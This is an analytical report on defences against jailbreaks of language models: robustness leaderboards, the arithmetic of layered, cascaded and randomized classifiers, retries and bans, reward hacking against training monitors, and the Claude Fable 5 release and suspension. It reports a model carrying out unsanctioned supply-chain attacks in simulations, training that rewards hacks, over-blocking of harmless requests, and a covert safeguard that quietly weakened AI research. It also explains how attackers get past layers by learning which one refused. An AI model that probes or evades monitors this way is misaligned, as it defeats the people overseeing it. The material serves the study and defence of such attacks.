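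AISI has tested newer models too, but without their safeguards. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI turned off the model's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt when nothing intervened. AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from December. Both models broke into a simulated company network that AISI had built with no deliberate way in, its hardest such test so far. These results don't measure resistance to search, but they do mean that a safeguard failure would be more serious.

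### Comparing dollars, hours and queries

| Unit | Who uses it | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Timm and colleagues | Model fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools | Building the tools, expert time, losing accounts, adaptive attacks |
| Hours | AISI | Expert time up to the first universal jailbreak | The expert's skill and past experience, computing costs, luck |
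| Discoveries per 1,000 queries | Cunningham and colleagues | How often a crowd of bounty hunters succeeds | Differences in skill, learning between tries, near-identical queries |

Both organisations tested GPT-5.5, so the first two units can be roughly compared. FAR.AI's 1,500 variants produced no universal jailbreak, whereas AISI's experts found one in six hours. An expert would have to charge nearly $2,400 an hour for six hours of work to cost $14,200. OpenAI had changed the safeguards between the two tests, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. Even so, hiring a skilled person could well be cheaper than random search when a model is well defended, and the dollar bound shouldn't be read as the price of breaking the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly says that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for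 one.

The third unit gives an idea of how sensitive the leaderboard is. In the first stage of the funnel, each model received 1,500 variants with 40 requests each, or 60,000 queries. Anthropic's production trial found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and at that rate a search of 60,000 would find nothing about 74% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because people and software search differently and the two studies define success differently, but a system with about as many weaknesses as Anthropic's would probably get a clean result on the leaderboard. On Grok 4.5, random search found about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 queries. That is roughly 200 times the rate in Anthropic's trial, which is hard to explain by differences in method.

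Account bans make real attacks harder in a way that none of the units measures. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach a set level of cyber risk and may restrict or ban them. An attacker who screened hundreds of variants with openly harmful requests would be fairly easy to notice, so bans would probably hinder random search more than they would hinder an expert who needs fewer tries.

### A minimum standard and the weakest model

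FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, such that no known or easily found version of the listed techniques reliably gets harmful help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. Failing it means that people can break the model with attacks that other companies already block with publicly described defences, including several kinds of monitoring. The standard seems fair, since two of the four companies had already met it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

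A standard based on a fixed list of attacks will probably become a less useful test once developers start working towards it. They can generate thousands of combinations of the listed techniques and train their classifiers on them, as FAR.AI encourages them to do. This would make the models safer against those attacks, but a pass would then be weaker evidence of safety against others. The same problem arises when a monitor is part of the training reward. FAR.AI plans to revise the list and has held some attacks back, which should help if those attacks differ enough from the listed ones.

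FAR.AI's main argument for a shared standard is that an attacker who fails with one model can try another, so overall safety depends on the least protected capable model within reach. Strictly, that includes models from outside the four companies on the leaderboard. Anyone who can download a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifiers around it, and the developer can't patch the copy. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests and the sample answers used in its grading. AISI accepts that protecting every model of a given capability is very difficult, because such models get cheaper to build each year. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worthwhile because they delay cheap, widespread access to dangerous help and give governments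 and others time to prepare.

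## Layered and randomized classifiers

FAR.AI attributes the strength of the best-defended models on its leaderboard to layers of safeguards that developers have refined for more than a year. A layer adds more protection when it catches attacks that the other layers miss.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that two detectors each miss 1 harmful case in 100, and that a case gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 1 harmful case in 10,000 gets through. If the second detector instead misses 30% of the cases the first misses, 3 in 1,000 get through, thirty times as many. The second detector is still useful because it catches 70% of what gets past the first, but it would catch 99% if the errors were independent.

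As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains, everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two detectors that read the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example above, ρ is only about 0.29. The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a smaller factor when the detectors are weak. Two detectors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 3.6%, compared with 1% if they were independent.

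In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap for detectors that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. One detector was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that a detector should block.

| Pair | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
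|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the mixed pair to about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little.

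A detector's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other detectors. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. The rules also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a domain they weren't written for, so it isn't enough for a detector to differ from the others. Nobody was trying to beat these detectors, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

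Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an attacker. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open-weight model, and ran automated attacks that took the safeguards into account. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. One safeguard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, cut this to 3%. The other six did little or nothing on their own, so the researchers tested them as a stack without the guard model. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against the stack, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. When tested separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, which would predict a 47% success rate against the stack. The stack therefore achieved less than half of the expected improvement, even though this prediction already allowed for overlap between the safeguards. The researchers point out that safeguards in a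 sequence can change the input to later ones, so separate tests can't fully predict the result.

Extra layers also made the model less useful. In a deliberately difficult test, it refused 26% of harmless requests with the guard model alone and 83% with all seven layers. With the extra layers, attack success fell from 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These models are small and old, and the guard model's strength depended on the attack. A second kind of attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

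Some overlap probably comes from cases that are difficult for every detector, and adding another detector may not help much with these. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards to differences in how easily the model gives in to each request. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty.

### What a refusal reveals

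Suppose that two independent layers each let through 1 attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 10,000 tries on average to pass both. If the response shows which layer refused, the attacker can get past the first layer in about 100 tries, keep what worked, and get past the second in about 100 more, for a total of about 200. This assumes that the first solution keeps working while the attacker changes the rest, which won't always be true. But Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work in which researchers defeated a safeguard pipeline one stage at a time.

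An attacker can realistically make a hundred tries. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an AI email assistant, the teams that eventually succeeded made an average of 89, 159 or 506 submissions before their first success, depending on which of three detectors they faced.

Even a layer that attackers eventually pass gives the defender time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) distinguishes a blockade, in which the layers together keep every attacker out, from a delay strategy, in which each layer slows attackers until the defender finds and removes them. If each failed try carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker facing one of the layers above has a 50% chance of getting through before being banned. Adding a second layer lowers that chance to 25% if the attacker can tell which layer refused, and to about 1% if not. In this example,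 hiding which layer refused helps much more than adding the second layer.

The timing of a refusal and the policy labels that Anthropic returns may show an attacker roughly how far an attempt got. Hiding this information completely is difficult because it also helps honest developers decide what to do next.

### Cascades and weighted scores

So far, any detector could block a case by itself. If the detectors are independent, this rule multiplies their miss rates and roughly adds their false positive rates. For example, two detectors that each have a 1% miss rate and a 1% false positive rate together miss 0.01% of harmful cases and flag about 2% of harmless ones.

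In a simple cascade, by contrast, the second detector checks only what the first one escalates, and the system blocks an exchange only if both classify it as harmful. The false positive rate falls to 0.01%, but about 2% of harmful cases get through, because a miss by either detector is enough. The operator can reduce these misses by setting a low threshold for the first detector. A false alarm from the first detector uses some compute but doesn't cause a refusal. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges ended in a flag.

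That system also keeps the probe's opinion after escalation:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the blocking threshold is 0. If the probe scores an exchange at +3 and the classifier scores it at −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = +0.75, so the system blocks it. If the probe's score were only +1, the final score would be −0.35 and the exchange would pass. The classifier can therefore offset a mildly positive probe score but not a strongly positive one. The classifier runs only when the probe's score is high enough for escalation, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches it.

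Combining these two detectors is useful because they seem to make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on the red-teaming exchanges from their first probe test, in which attackers were not trying to get past a probe. The probe's scores correlated less with those of an external classifier (a separate language model) than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. All of them learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's access to the guarded model's activations. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Combining two external classifiers used more compute and helped only modestly.

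This agrees with Yang's finding that detectors of different kinds make the best pairs. The comparison slightly favours the ensembles, because the researchers chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested on. But equal weights did almost as well for the pair that combined the probe and the classifier.

In Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, a small classifier processed all traffic and a larger one processed about 10% of it. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two-stage system used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In the production system, a probe uses almost no compute and the larger classifier runs only on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates, for a total of about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues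 report. Their 40-fold saving over the original exchange classifier also includes gains from newer models and more efficient software.

A cascade can also use a trained router instead of a score threshold. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router to predict which inputs a small guard model should pass to a larger one. The router used the larger model most often for a type of attack that the smaller one often misclassified, and less often for a well-known attack that was common in the smaller model's training data. The router may wrongly classify a new attack as easy and leave it to the smaller model.

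### Monitoring text, reasoning and activations together

Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring three things, each for a different reason:

- Filters on the input and output text catch direct violations and known attack patterns. They need to read common encodings and the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several turns.
- The model's reasoning can show that it is complying with a harmful request even when the final answer is encoded or translated. Reasoning also doesn't have to follow users' instructions about style, which may leave attackers with less control over it.
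- Activations are tied to the computation that produces the answer, so a monitor that reads them can be harder to get past by rewording.

The argument is plausible, but it is based on published defences and red-teaming experience, and FAR.AI did not compare stacks with and without each part. Anthropic's results support combining text and activations. The argument for using reasoning depends on models having little control over what they write in their reasoning, but OpenAI has reported more such control in GPT-6 Astra.

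Activation monitors can also fail badly. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a simple probe on Vicuna blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of those optimized by the main attack. Anthropic's probe, which was trained on examples of attacks, did far better on its own test set. Whether a monitor's training prepared it for attackers may therefore matter more than the kind of signal it uses.

### Smoothing and the value of randomness

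Randomness seems a natural defence against attackers who learn from refusals, since a detector that keeps changing is harder to study. Fan Yang (2018) made this case for spam filters and intrusion detection in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*. A filter should vary because a spammer who works out which features it uses can avoid them.

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applied a related idea to language models by making several copies of a prompt, changing random characters in each, and taking a vote over the results. This reduced the success rate of one well-known attack to near zero, and attacks adapted to the defence did no better than ordinary ones.

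Later tests were less favourable. Alotaibi and Ahmed's four-copy version reduced attack success only from 74% to 65% against prompts written in fluent language. Random typos probably ruin an attack that needs an exact string of characters, but leave a normal sentence readable. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that SmoothLLM caused many more false positives on some harmless datasets. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) still rates such methods highly effective against attacks on individual tokens, but recommends them only where the operator can spare the extra time and compute. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tests a newer version against an attack that targets the defended model directly, a stricter test than reusing old prompts.

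Randomness may not be what makes smoothing work. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied three randomized defences for image classifiers and built a version of each that always used the same noise. The fixed version of smoothing withstood attack as well as the random one once it voted over about five noisy copies of each image, so the benefit came from the voting. A second defence also worked almost as well with fixed noise. The third correctly classified 88% of attacked images with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but alternating between just three fixed patterns brought it back to 88%.

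### Retries and bans

Lucas and colleagues also show that randomness can help an attacker. If a random classifier handles an input correctly with probability p, it handles all N submissions of that input correctly with probability p^N, which falls as N grows. A fixed classifier gives the same result every time, so resending the input doesn't help the attacker. In their image tests, randomized smoothing became less robust than the fixed version as the number of submissions grew, even when each vote used 100 noisy copies.

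Suppose a random draw lets a particular attack through 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of 20 retries succeeds is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

This assumes, as Lucas and colleagues do, that retries take little effort and carry no risk. If the operator bans an account after three failures, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or 27%. An attacker with seven accounts gets 21 tries and is back to 89%, so the defence depends on how hard it is to replace an account. The rule could also get honest users banned, since a biologist could easily trigger three false positives in a day. Alternatively, the operator could make the random draw once per account, so that resending from the same account doesn't produce a new draw.

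Even with a fixed classifier, results can vary between attempts because the model behind it usually samples its answers. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The most effective family of attacks succeeded in about half of attempts. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 99.6% of the time when the prompts varied, and 93.6% of the time when the same prompt was resent.

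### Choosing a classifier at random

An operator could also keep several classifiers and choose one at random for each request. If one of five misses a particular attack, that attack gets through one time in five. Running all five and blocking the request if any of them flags it would stop the attack every time, but would take five times the compute and produce more false positives. Choosing at random therefore gives up most of the protection that layers offer in order to save compute.

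*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) presents lower compute as the main advantage. Its method trains a set of image classifiers from which one is picked at random, and the set matches the robustness of approaches that need more compute. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, had found that the usual test attacks make such ensembles look safer than they are. Under an attack designed for randomized ensembles, the ones they tested were more vulnerable than a single classifier with standard robust training.

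The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) reports that a 2023 defence for language models, which chose at random among several models, reduced attack success from 37.5% to 0%. Given what happened with image classifiers, this defence needs to be tested against attackers who know about the random choice and can retry.

Randomness has a firmer basis when it works like a password. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defence that marks off untrusted text with a separator chosen at random for each request. Even an attacker who knows the full list of separators has to guess which one is in use. With n separators, and a chance q of success after a wrong guess, the chance of a breach on one try is

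1/n + (1 − 1/n) × q

If n is 100 and q is 1%, this probability is about 2% per try. Over 50 tries it grows to 63%, so this defence also needs a limit on retries. A longer list reduces only the part due to lucky guesses.

### Guards that change over time

Updating a guard also means that attackers face a classifier that keeps changing. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues for continual updates because LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, blocked 72% of plain unsafe prompts but did much worse against attacks that weren't in its training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates updates by collecting examples from public datasets and summarizing newly published research on attacks. It uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of quality, which could be a weakness if someone popularized a misleading dataset.

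Updating a classifier can block an attack for every account at once, whereas randomizing the classifier leaves the attack working some of the time. But someone has to notice the attack before the classifier can be updated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production system that monitors the traffic screened by a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters, looks for new attack methods and new categories of harm, and updates the guard when it confirms a failure. The guard went through six rounds of updates.

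There is still little public evidence from production systems, especially on choosing among classifiers at random. The most useful measurement would be how many attempts skilled attackers need before and after each change to the defense, because a classifier that scores better on attacks it was just trained on may be no harder to beat with a new one.

### Random penalties in training

Bans protect a randomly chosen classifier from retries, but training has no equivalent. Suppose a developer has three monitors and picks one at random to judge each answer. In the earlier example from Wong and colleagues' coding task, a hack earned a reward of 3.5 and lost 3.0 if the monitor flagged it. If only one of the three monitors recognizes a certain hack, the penalty applies a third of the time and averages 1.0, which leaves an average reward of 2.5. Training therefore favours the hack over an honest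 attempt, which earned about 1.55 before any penalties for false positives.

The algorithm responds to the average penalty,

λ × (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + q₃v₃)

where λ is the size of the penalty, q is each monitor's chance of selection, and v is 1 if that monitor flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The random choice adds noise around this average, but over 1,000 such hacks the noise is typically only about 0.04. It may slow learning a little, but it doesn't change which behaviour pays best.

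This is consistent with the success of Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, whose errors were random. Each real monitor misses particular styles of hack, and choosing among monitors at random averages those patterns without removing them.

Using all the monitors for every answer is stronger, but the result depends on how the developer combines them. If each monitor adds a separate penalty, an answer that evades just one of them gets a higher reward, so training can get past them one at a time. This is similar to telling an attacker which layer refused. If the developer instead applies a single penalty whenever any monitor flags the answer, evading one monitor doesn't raise the reward as long as another still flags it.

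If three independent monitors each miss 1% of hacks, one hack in a million escapes all three. Even if every answer in a run of 102,400 were a hack, there would be about a 10% chance of sampling one that escapes. Real monitors' errors overlap, and training can change behaviour in ways this calculation ignores, so the protection would be weaker in practice. Combining the monitors into a single penalty also combines their false positives, which can make the task harder to learn.

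### Held-out detectors

Detectors used in the reward are no longer independent checks on the trained model, no matter how many there are. For a detector held out of training, the miss rate on misbehaviour that got past the others therefore matters more than the usual miss rate. In the opening example, the second detector misses 1% of all harmful cases but 30% of those that the first one misses. After training against the first, 30% is the better guide to how often the second will miss harmful cases.

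Yang's data show how much the choice of held-out detector could matter. One judge missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. A second judge missed 29 of those 59 (49%), while the rule set missed only 7 (12%). Nobody had trained a model against these detectors, so the exact numbers wouldn't apply to a model that had been. But they fit Wong and colleagues' result that held-out judges lost accuracy along with the judge used in the reward.

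Held-out detectors can also give a warning during training. If the monitor in the reward flags less and less cheating but the number of cases flagged by the held-out detector doesn't fall, the developer can stop the run. At deployment, a detector that reviews conversations later without blocking them plays a similar role, because it gives an attacker no immediate refusals to learn from. However, the developer can't use a held-out detector to directly improve the model in training, or a delayed review to stop a harmful answer.

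The check weakens each time its result influences what the developer does next, as in the earlier case of a developer who retries until a model passes. If a held-out detector passes 10% of misbehaving models, and all 20 runs produce misbehaving models, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. Selecting among 20 runs is much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, which gets feedback on every answer, but it is still optimization against the detector.

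Developers can limit this by deciding in advance how many attempts they will make. Stopping after three would leave a 27% chance of a false pass in the same example, assuming that the detector's errors are independent between runs. They can also keep a further detector for one final test. Such detectors are in limited supply because each needs labelled examples and errors that differ from those of the others. A held-out detector becomes less useful as a test faster if developers read what it flagged and repair the training accordingly than if they see only a pass or fail, because they learn more about what it detects. But developers often run the detector mainly to find out what went wrong.

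## What happened when classifier-guarded models were released

Paid red-teamers and researchers usually report the attacks that work. Once a company releases a guarded model, it also faces attackers who don't report them, and ordinary users whose harmless requests the classifiers may block. Much of the public record concerns Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, took it offline three days later because of a government order, and brought it back on July 1.

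### A weaker model as the fallback

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When one of these classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice.

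The fallback makes a false positive less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. It also limits what an attacker can gain from a bypass to the difference in capability between the two models. That difference is large in hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 does far better than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits, while Fable 5, with its classifiers running, does about as well as Opus 4.8.

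At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That is only an upper limit, but it suggests much more blocking than before. The system in the Sonnet 4.5 trial flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about 0.5% of sessions if each had ten exchanges and the flags were spread evenly. Part of the increase is presumably because the newer safeguards cover more topics.

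### How the safety margin works

Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories of request:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
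| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The safety margin consists of the blocked requests in the last two rows. It makes dangerous requests harder to disguise well enough to get through. As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10, dangerous requests score 7 or more, and the classifier blocks everything above 6.5. A disguise that lowers the score by 1 can then get a dangerous request through. If the classifier instead blocks everything above 4, the same disguise only lets through requests that would otherwise have scored up to 5, which are still low-risk. To get a dangerous request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by at least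 3.

A wider margin works only if disguises lower a request's score by a limited amount. It won't stop a universal jailbreak, which works however high the requests would otherwise have scored. Anthropic therefore distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests within the margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones.

Anthropic set a much larger cyber margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and blocked almost every biology query at launch.

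### What the tests before release had found

An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. By the 3/n rule used earlier for FAR.AI's leaderboard, this is compatible with an average of one discovery about every 333 hours. Outside organisations also hadn't found one that worked on long agentic tasks, but Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

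Another outside partner tried harmful single-turn requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Like the leaderboard's attacks, these were fixed in advance. Anthropic also ran an automated red-teamer that could adapt, take up to 400 turns, and rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted it better than Anthropic's earlier public models had. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic reported no success on more complex and realistic tasks, which implies some success on the simple ones.

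In the *System Card*, Anthropic judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It said it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks require enough time and resources that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

### The suspension in June

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent with concerns that Fable and Mythos could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

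Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the White House sent Anthropic a letter at about 5:30 the next evening, and that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The letter imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, so Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

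Administration officials gave Axios two main reasons for acting. They said that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and that it had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded to Amazon's report. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first dismissed the problem and wouldn't do anything about it, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve it.

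Amazon's finding may not have been the whole reason. The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic called it a global telecom company and said that Anthropic had revoked its access and the threat had not been necessary.

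### Was the bypass dangerous?

Anthropic argued that the bypass had given Amazon's researchers nothing they couldn't have got elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had bypassed only the safety margin, where the classifiers blocked routine defensive work.

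If those tests are right, the margin worked as intended. But they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and someone else might have got more out of the same technique. They also come from the company with the most to gain from the result. Anthropic does report that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

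This reflected a disagreement about what a developer should have to promise. An official criticized Anthropic for having known that a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had said so publicly at launch, and it still thinks that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. Axios likewise noted that one solution was to ensure nobody could jailbreak the models, but that this might not be achievable. The theorems of Ball and colleagues support this view for at least some models and filters. If a known possibility of jailbreaks were enough reason to withhold a model, developers could release hardly any capable models, so a workable rule has to consider how bad a particular jailbreak is.

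### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to this technique, and a persistent attacker could still get an occasional answer by retrying. Anthropic says such an answer may contain some information, but too little detail to help someone carry out a cyberattack.

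The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted the controls on June 30. However, the repair, a new classifier, flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which many customers use the model for.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic drew up a draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and governments could agree on which jailbreaks need an urgent response. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

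- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have.
- Breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops there and it is rated CJS-0. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything the June bypass unlocked, so it would presumably get this rating however easy it was to find or use. Reviewers can raise a score afterwards, for instance if there is no quick fix, but can't lower it.

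A jailbreak's severity rating therefore depends heavily on how one measures what attackers could already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. This seems reasonable, but it means that a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards. That might not reassure a government that worries about the total help available to attackers.

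The rating also depends on discoverability. A technique that a trusted researcher reports in confidence can score zero on this axis, while one that is already public gets the full score. The same jailbreak could therefore rate lower when someone reports it through Anthropic's bounty programme on HackerOne than when someone posts it online. That makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but how a jailbreak was disclosed doesn't matter for judging how strong the classifiers were.

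The scale can also be used to assess jailbreaks that people announce on social media. These claims are unconfirmed until somebody reproduces the result and tests how broadly the technique works. A screenshot of a single answer can't show that the technique works on other requests, and it rarely shows whether a weaker model would have given the same answer.

### Correcting the false positives

Users noticed the classifiers' wide safety margins right away. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that examples of blocked requests were already spreading online and that the cyber and biology filters seemed quite sensitive.

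The largest published correction came on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (by then Opus 5), so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

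Anthropic says it chose the broad classifier because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Someone who wanted help with coding probably benefited from that choice, and a biologist lost little compared with having no Fable 5 at all. Outsiders can't judge how much protection the extra blocking had provided, because Anthropic published the drop in fallbacks but no matching figure for harmful requests missed before and after. It says only that it verified the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

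A classifier can catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones if it gets better at telling them apart. This seems to have happened at Anthropic more than once. In 2025 the company said that false positives had fallen tenfold since it first described its classifiers, according to CyberScoop. In September 2026 it gave Fable 5.1 a wider cyber margin than Fable 5 because the new model was more capable, yet Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though that doesn't rule out less severe ones.

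Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* offers one small comparison with another company. It reports that the share of tasks on the FrontierBench benchmark that triggered Anthropic's classifiers fell from 42% to 5%, while "Sol", presumably OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, never triggered its own. Mowshowitz adds that measures of adversarial robustness changed little, and wonders why Anthropic couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable. Since GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Fable 5 on FAR.AI's leaderboard, at least some of Anthropic's blocking may have been unnecessary for that level of robustness, though a wide margin might matter more against adaptive attacks.

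Classifiers can't sort some requests correctly from the text alone. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing, differing only in whether the work is authorized. Anthropic therefore offers verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved users less restrictive safeguards. This reduces false positives without weakening the classifier that anonymous attackers face, but a criminal who passes verification or steals an approved account can more easily find an attack that works.

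### Blocks that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that worked without users being notified. It applied to work on building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or setting up large training runs. Anthropic explained in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. According to the original wording, which Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves, Fable 5 would stay in use in these cases instead of falling back to another model. Methods such as prompt changes or steering vectors, which shift a model's activations in a chosen direction, would make it less effective.

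AI researchers objected strongly. People doing legitimate machine learning work could not tell whether the safeguard had affected their results, as Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* points out. Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and apologized. Flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, and developers using the API get a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic kept the restriction itself and justified it partly on national security grounds. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely.

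*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company added that invisible safeguards can have a narrower target and so cause very few false positives, which had let it ship quickly.

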